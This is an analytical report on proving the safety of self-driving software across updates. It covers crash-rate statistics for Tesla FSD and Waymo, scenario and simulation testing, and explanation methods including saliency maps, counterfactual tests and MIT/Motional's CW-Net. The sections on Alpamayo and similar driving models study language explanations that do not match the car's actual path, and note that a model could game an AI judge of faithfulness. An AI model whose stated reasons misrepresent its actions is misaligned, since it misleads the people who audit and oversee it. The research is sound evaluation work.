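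The totals make FSD look better than the separate rows do, because 70% of its distance was on motorways, compared with 51% for manual driving. The overall manual rate is 3.6 times the FSD rate. If the FSD cars had crashed at the manual rate on each type of road, they would have had 8.4 collisions, only 2.8 times the actual three. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. *Article 39*, a dossier supporting Tesla's request for exemptions from European rules, acknowledges that Tesla's fleet studies do not control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the situation.

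A human supervised all of these kilometres, so the record reflects the car and driver together. RDW says the system is at least as safe as other driver assistance, and credits the strict monitoring of drivers. If a new version made twice as many mistakes and drivers caught all the extra ones, the collision count would not change, so the record gives no bound on how the car would perform alone.

A count of driver interventions would help separate the two contributions. According to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026), by December RDW had still seen no incident that required it to intervene, but there were no figures for distance driven or driver interventions. Without the distance driven, the longer period without such an incident cannot be used to tighten the bound.

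### What an update does to the evidence

The rule of three assumes that λ stays constant, but an update can change it. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that the changes RDW approved in November included a lower cap on how far the system may exceed the speed limit. Slower driving probably makes the system safer, but the version with the new cap differs slightly from the one that drove the 24 million km.

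Suppose Tesla had released a new version every month while its Dutch cars drove 12 million km a month. After 50 months the cars would have covered the required 600 million km, but no version would have driven more than 12 million. If there had been no deaths, each version's own record would give an upper bound of 250 deaths per billion km. Pooling all the kilometres would lower the bound to 5 per billion, but only for the average rate across the 50 versions.

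One of those versions could have been much worse than the rest. At ten times the assumed human death rate, it would have caused an average of 0.6 deaths in its month, with a 55% chance of causing none. Kilometres driven by older versions are evidence of the newest one's safety only if something beyond the crash record shows that the versions behave alike.

An update can also change where people use the system. In North America the motorway share of FSD driving fell from 68% in 2024 to 63% in 2025, and Tesla attributes the shift to version 13, released at the end of 2024. The older versions were therefore driven on an easier mix of roads. With a larger fleet, evidence on each version accumulates faster. EVwire describes a later Tesla dataset covering about 70,000 users in five European countries between April and August 2026. Adding countries brings in different roads and driving habits as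 well as more kilometres.

### Scenario tests

A company can put each new version through the same difficult situations within days. Tesla reports more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities. Each test was an encounter with a predefined road element, such as a traffic light, crossing or roundabout. Tesla reports no safety-critical events and an overall pass rate above 99%. The lowest rate it highlights is 98.9% for roundabouts, or about 77 failures in 6,974 tests. RDW ran more than 1,000 of its own tests on test tracks and public roads.

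High pass rates can still leave many failures on the road. Tesla reports a 99.9% pass rate for yielding to cyclists. If a car has to yield to a cyclist once every 10 km, that rate implies a failure every 10,000 km, or 100 per million km. Most would end harmlessly because the cyclist brakes or the supervisor takes over. To estimate risk from scenario results, an assessor takes each type of situation and multiplies how often it occurs by how often the car fails in it and by how likely a failure is to cause harm, then adds up the results. The test measures only the failure rate, so the other two numbers have to come from traffic and crash data.

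The rule of three also applies to tests, so zero safety-critical events in 230,000 tests gives an upper bound of 1.3 events per 100,000 tests. If a city street has five tested elements per kilometre, the tests amount to 46,000 km of driving, and the upper bound is 65 events per million km. That is far too high to establish safety against rare harms. Repeated passes through the same junctions are also not fully independent, so the true bound is even higher.

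A larger problem is that scenario tests cover only situations that somebody chose. Engineers who rerun a fixed set after every update will gradually tune the network to it, even if they never train on the test recordings. A regulator can guard against this by keeping some scenarios secret, but outsiders then find it harder to check its conclusions (the Dutch tests have already caused a dispute over secrecy). Small private test sets also have little statistical power. A version that passed all of 1,000 independent tests could still fail 0.3% of the time.

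### Simulation and proof that it is credible

Simulation can cover far more distance than any test fleet, and engineers can fill it with near-misses instead of empty motorway. But 600 million simulated kilometres without a death bound the death rate only in the simulator. The real rate also includes deaths from causes that the simulator leaves out, and more simulated driving does not reduce the uncertainty about those. For example, if the simulator never renders low sun on a wet road, a billion simulated kilometres will not show how the car handles those conditions.

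A company that tests new versions in a simulator has to show that the simulator is credible for that purpose. One way is to run a set of tests on a track, recreate them in the simulator and compare when the car brakes, which path it takes and how close it comes to other road users. The engineers should decide beforehand how much the results may differ, and use tests that played no part in building the simulator. An end-to-end system works from pixels, so they should also check that the network plans much the same path from a simulated image as from the real image of the same scene. If it doesn't, the simulation may be testing its reaction to artificial textures.

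This evidence has limits too. If simulator and track agree in all of 200 paired tests, the disagreement rate for tests of that kind could still be as high as 1.5%, by the rule of three. The agreement is also weak evidence about situations too dangerous to stage on a track, which are the main reason for using simulation. A flaw in the simulated images that did not affect the old network may affect a retrained one, so engineers have to repeat at least part of the comparison after each update.

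### Milder events as early indicators

Emergency braking, sharp swerves and light collisions happen far more often than deaths, so data from a large fleet can show within days if an update has, for example, doubled the rate of one of them. In North America, Tesla reports 74% to 84% fewer automatic emergency braking activations with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. It also reports 83% to 95% fewer episodes of harsh acceleration.

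Such indicators help only if they rise and fall with serious harm. Tesla's own figures, which critics dispute, suggest that the link is weak. Major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent with FSD, a smaller reduction than for emergency braking, so an estimate based on the braking figures would have overstated the improvement in collisions. A network trained to drive smoothly may brake hard less often partly because it anticipates hazards and partly because it fails to brake hard when it should.

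The ratio of injury crashes to serious-injury crashes also differs between humans and machines. Waymo's Safety Impact page gives a human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes and 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, about 18 to one. Waymo's robotaxis had roughly 60 injury crashes for every serious one. That ratio is very uncertain because it is based on only three serious crashes, but an assessor who applied the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have expected about ten serious ones. The ratio may change again after an update, for example if the new version has fewer gentle rear-end collisions but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian.

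### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Bayesian statistics lets an assessor use an old version's record without treating it as fully valid for the new version. The assessor starts with a range of plausible rates, called the prior, and narrows it as evidence arrives. The old record can form part of the prior, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how far it applies to the new version. If neither version has caused a death and the assessor otherwise initially treats all rates as equally plausible, the upper bound is about 3 / (*w* × old distance + new distance). The table shows the result for an old version with 600 million km and a new one with 12 million.

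| Weight of the old record | Effective distance | 95% upper bound per billion km |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 612 million km | 4.9 deaths |
| 0.5 | 312 million km | 9.6 deaths |
| 0.1 | 72 million km | 42 deaths |
| 0 | 12 million km | 250 deaths |

The weight largely determines the result, and there are too few crash data to estimate it. It has to come from comparing the two versions in replay, simulation and silent running, but no standard formula converts, say, a 1.2% regression rate into a weight. A company eager to release the update will tend to argue for a high one. A single weight is also crude, because an update may leave motorway driving almost unchanged but alter how the car responds to cyclists. Separate weights for different situations would be more accurate, but each would be based on less data.

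Kilometres driven by the old version can also contribute only so much. Suppose that, after all the comparisons and the new version's first 12 million km, a 10% chance remains that the update changed something important and the old record is irrelevant. If the record is irrelevant, the chance that the true rate exceeds λ is e^(−λ × 12 million). Multiplying by the 10% chance gives a result that falls to 5% only when λ is about 58 deaths per billion km. The 95% bound for the new version can't be lower than this, even if the old version had driven a trillion kilometres without a death. To lower the bound, the company must either compare the versions more thoroughly or drive the new one further.

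### Waymo's crash comparisons

Waymo has the longest driverless record for which outsiders can compare crashes with miles driven. Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that this comparison divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. A news report, *Waymo is still good at avoiding serious distraction and death*, gives the raw counts and quotes Waymo's conclusion that it needed more miles to judge serious injuries.

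Waymo now publishes figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, using the same criteria for selecting crashes. The later counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the 95% intervals use the exact Poisson method, as Waymo does.

| Outcome | To January 2025: crashes, and rate per million miles | To June 2026: crashes, and rate per million miles | Human benchmark to June 2026 |
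|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 48: 0.85 (0.62 to 1.12) | about 183: 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 18: 0.32 (0.19 to 0.50) | about 80: 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 2: 0.04 (0.004 to 0.13) | 3: 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance, but their exact size depends on the human benchmark. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to police, and Waymo raises the benchmark to account for these. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark also varies greatly by city. Waymo's injury rate is slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix (0.67 against 0.56), but its reported reduction is larger there (90% against 71%) because the San Francisco benchmark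 is more than three times as high. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, filtered crashes differently but reached the same broad conclusion. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* explains that the researchers started with 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024 and estimated that police would have recorded only 22% of them if a human had been driving. For Waymo, that left 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.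 In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small.

Comparing a self-driving car with an average driver doesn't show whether a human driving a modern car would be as safe. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study that made both comparisons. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than recent cars with driver assistance.

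Some safety advocates still call Waymo's data incomplete, as Hawkins (2026) reported in The Verge. One gap is that Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when a robotaxi stops abruptly and two cars behind it collide with each other. Waymo does this because police data on human drivers also omit vehicles that nothing touched, but robotaxis may cause such crashes at a different rate than people do. Other companies are harder to assess because only Waymo volunteered its mileage to the IIHS researchers, who could not calculate a meaningful rate for anyone else.

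All these figures pool many software versions. On average, the versions Waymo released had far fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, which is evidence that its release process has worked. Subtracting the earlier counts from the later ones gives a rough check on whether performance has slipped. Between the two dates, Waymo's cars had about 135 injury crashes in 214.6 million miles, or 0.63 per million, compared with 0.85 per million before the first date. The later versions were therefore no worse on average, although the mix of cities also changed.

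The pooled crash rate could still hide a single bad version. Waymo averaged 12.6 million miles a month between those dates. If one version drove the whole fleet for a month with twice the usual rate of injury crashes, it would have about 17 instead of 8.5. Waymo could notice that in the month's data, but the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles. An increase in serious-injury crashes would be harder to detect, even for Waymo, because a version with five times the usual rate would have about an even chance of finishing its month without one.

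## Explaining a decision after it has been made

Crash rates show how often a version fails, but not why it made a particular decision. To find that out, engineers and auditors usually apply explanation methods to the finished network. Researchers call the results post-hoc explanations. (The designers of CW-Net built the explanation into the planner instead.)

Suppose a car with an end-to-end system brakes behind a van that is stopping at a red light, and the car's network responds only to the shrinking gap between them. Most people would say the car braked because the light was red. That explanation is plausible because it fits everything visible in the scene, but it is not faithful, because the car would have braked just as hard if the van had been stopping at a green light. The mistake does no harm here, but the car could fail to stop at a red light with nothing in front of it, and an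 auditor who had accepted the explanation would have no reason to test that case.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map over the camera image that shows which regions most influenced the network's output. The software can work backwards from the output to calculate how much the braking would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then colour each pixel by the size of that change (its gradient). It can also cover one region with a grey patch, run the network again and record how much the braking changes, then repeat this for every other region. In the example, covering the van cuts the braking from 3.0 to 0.1 m/s², while covering the traffic light leaves it at 3.0, so the map shows the van as bright and the light as dark.

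Plain gradients can miss a cause. If the network is already braking as hard as it can for a van, making the van's pixels slightly brighter barely changes the output, so their gradients are close to zero. One refinement, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients over a series of images from a blank one to the real one. Another, Grad-CAM, uses gradients at the last layer that still keeps the image's layout, which gives a coarser map.

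If a further test confirms a saliency map, an auditor may conclude that the output depends on the marked region. *Explainability of Deep Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zablocki and Ben-Younes, 2021) describes such a test on PilotNet, NVIDIA's early steering network. The steering changed significantly when researchers shifted only the regions the map had marked, but hardly changed when they shifted everything else.

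Even a correct heat map shows only where the network responded, so a bright patch over the van could mean that its brake lights or its size mattered. Some influences, such as lighting, weather or the layout of the whole scene, have no specific location, and Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) point out in *Driving the Wrong Way* that a heat map can hardly show a response to them. In one planner they studied, the image-processing layers also created high values in the centre of the image that could hide the real signal.

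Some saliency maps do not depend on what the network has learned. Zablocki and Ben-Younes recount that in 2018, Adebayo and colleagues applied saliency methods to an untrained network with random weights. A faithful method should produce a very different map for this network from the one it produces for a trained network, but some methods still behaved like edge detectors. Such a method would outline both the van and the traffic light, whichever had caused the braking. Passing this sanity check does not show that a method is faithful, since its maps can depend on the weights and still rank the regions wrongly.

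*Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) compared four methods of mapping which parts of an image matter to a driving network, using three networks. One of them, object masking, covers a whole object, such as a vehicle, and measures the effect on the network's output. To test each method, the researchers covered the regions it ranked highest, a little more at a time, up to 60% of the image. If a method has found the regions that matter, the network's outputs should quickly stop matching its original ones. The fidelity score is the area under the curve of agreement plotted against the share of the image covered, so a lower score means a more faithful map. Five licensed drivers also rated how convincing the maps were, from 1 to 5.

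| Method | LRCN-18: fidelity score, rating | LRCN-50: fidelity score, rating | 3D-CNN: fidelity score, rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object masking | 30.9, 4.20 | 40.0, 3.52 | 33.4, 3.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.0, 3.31 | 42.2, 2.74 | 39.0, 3.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.1, 3.25 | 47.3, 2.91 | 38.6, 3.20 |
| Plain gradients | 44.3, 3.43 | 46.4, 2.99 | 39.4, 3.24 |

Object masking had the best fidelity score and the best rating on every network. But it finds important objects by covering them, which is almost what the fidelity test does, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this favours it. Among the other three methods, the drivers found plain gradients the most convincing on every network, although this method was the least faithful on two of them, so convincing maps need not be faithful. The differences in rating are small and come from only five people. The task was also much simpler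 than driving, because the networks only had to judge from two frames whether the car could accelerate, steer left or steer right.

### Decoded intermediate outputs

Engineers obtain readable outputs from an end-to-end network, such as detected vehicles or forecasts of their motion, by attaching a small decoder to one of the network's internal layers and training the decoder on labelled recordings. They may train it together with the driving network or add it afterwards. In the example, the decoder takes the features from the braking frame, draws a box around the van, predicts that the van will stop and marks the light as red.

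An auditor may conclude that the network's features contained enough information to identify the red light, so the camera had not, for instance, been blinded by the sun. However, Zablocki and Ben-Younes warn that the network may not use the information its features contain. In the example, the decoder is right about the light, but the light had nothing to do with the braking. An auditor also cannot safely infer that the planner ignored a pedestrian whom the decoder missed, because the decoder itself may be at fault.

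To find out whether a planner uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it inside the network and see whether the driving changes. Motzkus and Bernhard did this with GTRS, a research planner that scores possible paths on separate criteria, such as avoiding collisions, making progress and obeying traffic lights. They used a sparse autoencoder, an added network that rewrites the planner's features as a combination of 256 new ones, of which at most 64 are active at a time. Because so few are active, each is more likely to stand for one recognisable thing. The researchers worked out what a feature stood for from the images that activated it most.

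In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active but counted against the path the planner chose, which went straight on. A decoder would have shown that the markings were there, but not which way they influenced the decision.

Several other features responded to a vehicle ahead. The researchers measured each feature's influence by replacing it with its average value and recording how the scores changed. The vehicle-ahead features affected every score, including the one for obeying traffic lights, probably because a close vehicle in front often means the car is near a junction. So in a real planner, the traffic-light score depends partly on something other than the light, much as in the braking example.

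Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three features that seemed to do harm. The planner's overall score on the NAVSIM driving benchmark rose from 0.496 to 0.593. Its score for staying on the drivable road rose from 0.746 to 0.875, but its score for progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the planner became more cautious. These results are good evidence that the three features affect the driving, but weaker evidence that anyone understands them, since the researchers chose them for their influence on the scores rather than for what they represented. Adding the autoencoder had lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.496, so the explanation applies to a slightly different planner from the original.

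### Counterfactual tests

A counterfactual test changes one element of a scene and checks whether the decision changes. The auditor removes an element, such as a van or a light, from the recorded frames, runs the network on the edited frames and compares the result with the original. The auditor must be able to run the network but doesn't need to see its weights, so a company could allow the test without disclosing them. The table shows how hard three hypothetical networks would brake, in m/s².

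| What the network responds to | Light and van | Light only | Van only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the van | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Only the light | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Either of them | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

All three networks brake identically in the recorded scene and differ only in the edited scenes. The last row shows why an auditor should also remove elements in combination. The network in that row brakes just as hard when either the van or the light is removed, so an auditor who removed only one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Yet it is the only one of the three networks that would be safe at this junction.

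An auditor can conclude from a successful test that the element made a difference in that scene, but it might make none in another, for example at night. The edit must also be realistic. Zablocki and Ben-Younes describe a scene where the light is green, vehicles are passing and pedestrians are waiting. If an auditor changes only the light to red, the vehicles keep moving and the pedestrians keep waiting, which would rarely happen on a real road. The auditor can learn little about the network's normal behaviour from its reaction to such a scene. Changes too small for a person to see can also alter a network's output without revealing any meaningful cause.

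Removing an object cleanly takes care. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used software that erases an object together with its shadow and reflections. Five people rated its results at 4.61 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.40 and 3.65 for two alternatives. The researchers still had to discard scenes with visible traces, such as the red glare of a removed vehicle's tail light. In the braking example, that glare alone might make the network brake, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the van had not mattered.

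Motzkus and Bernhard found that removing the rear camera's image from another planner, iPad, left its internal features unchanged. Any explanation of iPad's behaviour that mentions a vehicle visible only in that camera must therefore be unfaithful.

### Language explanations

A language model attached to the driving system can answer "why did you brake?" in a sentence. In one design, a separate network receives the images and the driving output and writes the answer. It learns from sentences people wrote about recorded drives, so it picks up what people tend to say about such scenes. If the car brakes at a red light, the network is likely to answer "the light was red" even if the driving network was responding to something else.

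Zablocki and Ben-Younes describe a version that trains the explaining network to give weight to the same image regions as the driving network. These "attention" weights are doubtful evidence of what caused a decision, because researchers found that in language tasks they could usually shuffle such weights without changing the result.

Newer systems write a reason before they produce a path. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, a vision-language model takes in the camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a sentence that links a decision to its cause. A second network then generates the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that this second network uses the language model's whole internal state, which includes the images and motion as well as the sentence. The path can therefore be based on the images rather than the sentence. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*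 (2026) describes some other designs in which the text and the path come from shared visual features and the path does not explicitly depend on the text.

The explanation also depends on how NVIDIA prepared its training examples, which *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes. Annotators watched recorded drives, marked possible causes in the two seconds before a decision and wrote a sentence linking those causes to the decision. Models such as GPT-5 labelled most of the data. NVIDIA's rules favour the most immediate cause, so if the car is not first in the queue at a red light, the sentence should name the stopped vehicle ahead instead of the light. A model trained this way would probably generate a sentence naming the van as the reason for braking. That happens to be true of the network in the example, but a network that had braked for the light would probably generate the same sentence.

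An auditor may therefore treat the sentence as a suggestion about the cause and check it with a counterfactual test.

### Does the path follow the stated reason?

NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning improved the quality of Alpamayo-R1's reasoning by 45%, as judged by another AI model, and the consistency between its reasoning and its actions by 37%. These are relative improvements, so they do not show how often the reasoning and actions agree. Even if they always agreed, the reasoning might not have caused the actions, because the images could have led the model both to write "slow down" and to slow down.

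Manalu and colleagues tested whether the paths generated by four models depended on the models' reasoning. They kept the images fixed, edited the reasoning and had the model generate a new path. Any change of wording might affect the path, so they also paraphrased the reasoning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. When the unedited reasoning named left or right, they also checked whether the path ended on that side. The table shows their results for the three models they tested on 349 real driving events, with distances averaged along the whole path.

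| Model | Shift after deleting the text | Shift after negating the decision with a template | Shift after a language model rewrote the decision | Shift after blanking the cameras | Path matches stated direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.04 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.10 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 0.01 m | 0.60 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 (46%) |

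AutoVLA usually goes in the direction it states, but negating its stated decision barely changes its path, while deleting the text changes it much more. Its path seems to depend more on whether there is text than on what the text says. Changing the content of the text does affect Alpamayo-1.5's path, but the largest effect is only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Its stated direction matches its path about as often as would be expected by chance, though this measure may understate the agreement. It counts only the side on which the path ends, so a car that moves left around a parked van on a road that bends right could appear to contradict its explanation.

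The researchers also removed the object that each model had named as its reason. None of the new explanations still cited the object as present, which is encouraging, but the model's path did not always match its new explanation. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it was moving right because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it was moving left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed roughly the same.

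Other tests of Alpamayo-1.5 have given conflicting results on how much its reasoning affects its driving. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted reasons that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene, and found no measurable influence on the path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites a benchmark, VLADriveBench, which found that in the CARLA simulator the reasoning did shape Alpamayo-1.5's actions, though not those of another model, ORION. The results of Manalu and colleagues fall between the two. Test conditions may explain some of the difference, since a change of 0.6 m looks minor in a single prediction but could build up in a simulator that runs the model repeatedly. An auditor should not rely on any one of these results to decide whether Alpamayo-1.5's explanations are faithful.

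A system's actions can also change while its explanation stays the same. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites work in which small changes to the camera images altered Alpamayo-R1's actions but not its stated reasons. In some cases, the change in action was enough to cause a collision. An investigator who read only the stated reasons would see no sign that anything had gone wrong.

Researchers are now trying to train models to be faithful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training on American driving scenarios with an added reward for faithful reasoning, then testing on about 20,000 German ones. Google's Gemini judges faithfulness in the test, so a model could also score well by writing unfaithful explanations that Gemini rates highly. Editing the reasoning text and measuring whether the car's path changes would be a useful independent check.

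### Whether an explanation survives an update

No published study appears to have tested an explanation method on one version of a driving system and then repeated the test on the next. The two Alpamayo models provide the closest evidence. According to Manalu and colleagues, they share an architecture and differ only in that Alpamayo-1.5 was trained further with reinforcement learning. (The Alpamayo-R1 they tested had no reinforcement learning, so their results do not check NVIDIA's 37% figure.) Negating the stated decision moved the path six times as far in Alpamayo-1.5 as in Alpamayo-R1, while deleting the text had a clear effect in Alpamayo-R1 but almost none in Alpamayo-1.5. An auditor who assumed that the Alpamayo-R1 results also held for Alpamayo-1.5 would have been wrong about both effects.

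The 2024 comparison also suggests that changing a network can change which explanation method is more faithful. Grad-CAM was more faithful than plain gradients on LRCN-18 but less faithful on LRCN-50, although the two models differ mainly in the depth of their image-processing networks. Decoders and autoencoders may be even more fragile, because they learn what the old version's features mean, and retraining can change those meanings. An old decoder attached to a new version might still draw neat boxes, but in the wrong places. Engineers would have to retrain or at least recheck these tools after each update, and an auditor could not assume that feature 58 still stood for the same thing.

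Counterfactual scenes are easier to reuse after an update because the edits are made to the images and do not depend on the network's internal features. Suppose an auditor has 200 scenes with a red light and a vehicle stopping ahead. The old and new versions both brake in all 200, so comparing passes and failures would show no regressions. With the vehicle removed, the old version still brakes for the light in 196 scenes, but the new one does so in only 150. The update has made the car more dependent on the vehicle ahead, so the auditor should ask for more tests in which the car reaches a red light first.

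## Building the explanation into the planner

When a finished network brakes behind a van at a red light, an auditor has to run tests to find out whether it responded to the van or the light. Some designers try to avoid this problem by making the decision pass through something a person can read. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one such design, the concept bottleneck, in which an encoder turns an image into scores for a predefined set of concepts and a classifier makes its prediction from those scores alone. In a driving system, the concepts might be "red light" and "vehicle stopping ahead". If only those two scores can affect the brakes, and only the second is high, then recognising a red light was not the reason the car braked.

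A person can also correct a wrong score and see whether the decision changes. But *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) notes that the second stage may be a black-box network. In that case, people can see the scores that went into the decision but not how the network combined them.

In *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) describe a network that first chooses an action, such as stopping, from a dashboard image. It then feeds that action into a module that picks reasons from 21 categories. The researchers argue that a module has to know the decision to explain it. This may make the reasons fit the actions better, but a reason computed after the decision cannot have caused it, so the explanation has to come first. Their main measure counts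 how often both action and reason match the labels in a dataset, so a plausible reason can count as correct even if it had no influence on the action.

### How CW-Net chooses a path

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) adds a concept bottleneck to an existing planner. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional first described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and Nature published the final paper on 2 September 2026.

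The original planner generates candidate paths and scores each one. An encoder *E* combines *h*, a description of the scene, with a candidate path and produces a list of unnamed features. A final layer, the reward layer, turns those features into a score, and the car follows the path with the highest score. CW-Net inserts a concept classifier *C* after the encoder and replaces the reward layer with a new one, *R′*, which receives only the concept scores. The car then follows the path with the highest value of

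*R′*(*C*(*E*(*h*, path))).

The researchers freeze the original network, so its encoder does not change while they train the added parts. *C* learns from labelled scenes to predict concepts that people can understand, such as "close to cyclist". *R′* learns to make the same choices as the original planner. The MIT News article *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports 130 million training examples, each labelled with several concepts.

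Suppose a van has stopped ahead and a cyclist is riding to the car's left. For illustration, let *R′* multiply progress by 2, then subtract 3 times the stopped-vehicle score and 4 times the cyclist score. (The real layer need not be this simple.)

| Candidate path | Progress | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to cyclist | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue in lane | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.3 |
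| Move left around the van | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −1.9 |
| Stop behind the van | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.0 |

The car stops, and an engineer can work out why with arithmetic, without editing any images. If the stopped-vehicle score for the first path were 0.2 instead of 0.9, that path would score 0.8 and the car would continue. If the cyclist score for the second path were 0.1, that path would score 0.9 and the car would move left, towards the cyclist. The chosen path has low scores for both hazards, so a useful display has to take into account the scores of the rejected paths, which explain the stop.

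Motzkus and Bernhard attached their autoencoder at the same point in a planner, directly before the scoring step. Its features had no names, whereas CW-Net's concepts are named from the start but limited to what people thought to label.

### Three cases on the road

Motional installed CW-Net in one of its robotaxis, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. Accounts of the test location differ. Kenny and colleagues describe a closed course and a private lot, while MIT News describes a private track. Momchil Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the paper's senior authors, also mentions public roads around Las Vegas. Tomov (2026) writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the car used an earlier, experimental planner with "notable gaps", which gave CW-Net something to explain.

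In one case the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle" although no vehicle was there. Tomov concludes that the planner was "hallucinating" one because of its training data.

Removing the cone had already disproved the driver's theory without any help from CW-Net, and the display then provided a better one. But Tomov's conclusion still needs checking, because the mistake could have arisen in the original planner's features or in the added classifier. If *C* misread harmless features, the car with CW-Net would stop where the original planner would have driven on. Engineers could test this by running the original planner on the same recordings.

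The second case is more worrying. The car reliably stopped for a cyclist, so the safety driver believed that the planner was taking the cyclist into account. CW-Net's concepts suggested that it wasn't, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner's chosen path would have caused a collision and that a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car.

This case also limits Tomov's claim about the design: "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it." Here, a backup system outside the bottleneck braked the car. CW-Net can explain the planner's choice of path, but people in the car experience the combined behaviour of the planner and everything that can override it. To explain that behaviour, the display would have to show which of them was in control.

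The remaining case, which involved parked vehicles, provides less evidence about the bottleneck because the researchers tested it with a parallel variant of CW-Net, in which the concepts were not used to choose the path. This variant worked more like a decoder attached to a finished network. Its explanation may still have been correct, but the network's structure did not guarantee it.

### The online study

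The researchers also ran an online study, because three cases and an experienced driver cannot show whether explanations help ordinary people. In the preprint version, with 120 participants, average agreement with a wrong account of the car's behaviour was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. This large difference suggests that the explanations led people to doubt the wrong account. For the published paper, MIT News describes larger online studies of non-experts, based on real driving situations in Las Vegas. It reports that explanations significantly improved predictions of what the car would do, but gives no figures.

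The study measured beliefs, and its participants were not driving. Someone may correctly believe that the planner ignores cyclists and still take over too late. A supervising driver would also have to read the display while watching the road, which could take up some of the attention the explanation was meant to direct.

### What the claim of causal faithfulness covers

MIT News and Tomov both describe CW-Net's explanations as causally faithful, meaning that the displayed concepts determine the planner's choice. In the full version of CW-Net, the concept scores do determine that choice, because *R′* has no other input. However, a concept's name may not accurately describe what its score contains.

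The labels are often wrong. Kenny and colleagues report in the preprint that 23% of positive concept labels were correct (precision) and that the classifier found 77% of real instances (recall). If a concept applied in 100 of 10,000 scenes, a classifier with those rates would find 77 of them and raise about 258 false alarms. It would label about 97% of all scenes correctly, but would be wrong roughly three out of four times that it reported the concept. MIT News says that the large training set enables CW-Net to identify concepts accurately, but gives no rate. The published system may be better than the preprint's.

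An explanation can be faithful even if it describes something that isn't there. If *C* wrongly detects a stopped vehicle and *R′* makes the car brake, then "approaching stopped vehicle" names the cause. An engineer can use that to find the fault, but a passenger may think there is a vehicle ahead and look for it.

Missing labels are harder to interpret. With 77% recall, the classifier misses 23 of every 100 real instances, so a missing "close to cyclist" label on one approach is only weak evidence that the planner ignores cyclists. Repeated approaches add less evidence than independent tests would, because the classifier may fail for the same reason each time. In the cyclist case, the later analysis of the braking was the stronger evidence.

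A concept score can also carry hidden information, which researchers call leakage. For example, *C* might give the stopped van a score of 0.90 when the next lane is empty and 0.97 when a lorry is approaching in it, while the display reads "approaching stopped vehicle" both times. If *R′* learns to brake harder above 0.95, the lorry affects the decision even though no displayed concept refers to it. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) explains that networks often encode such extra information during training because it improves their accuracy, and that the more they leak, the less of their reasoning people can see.

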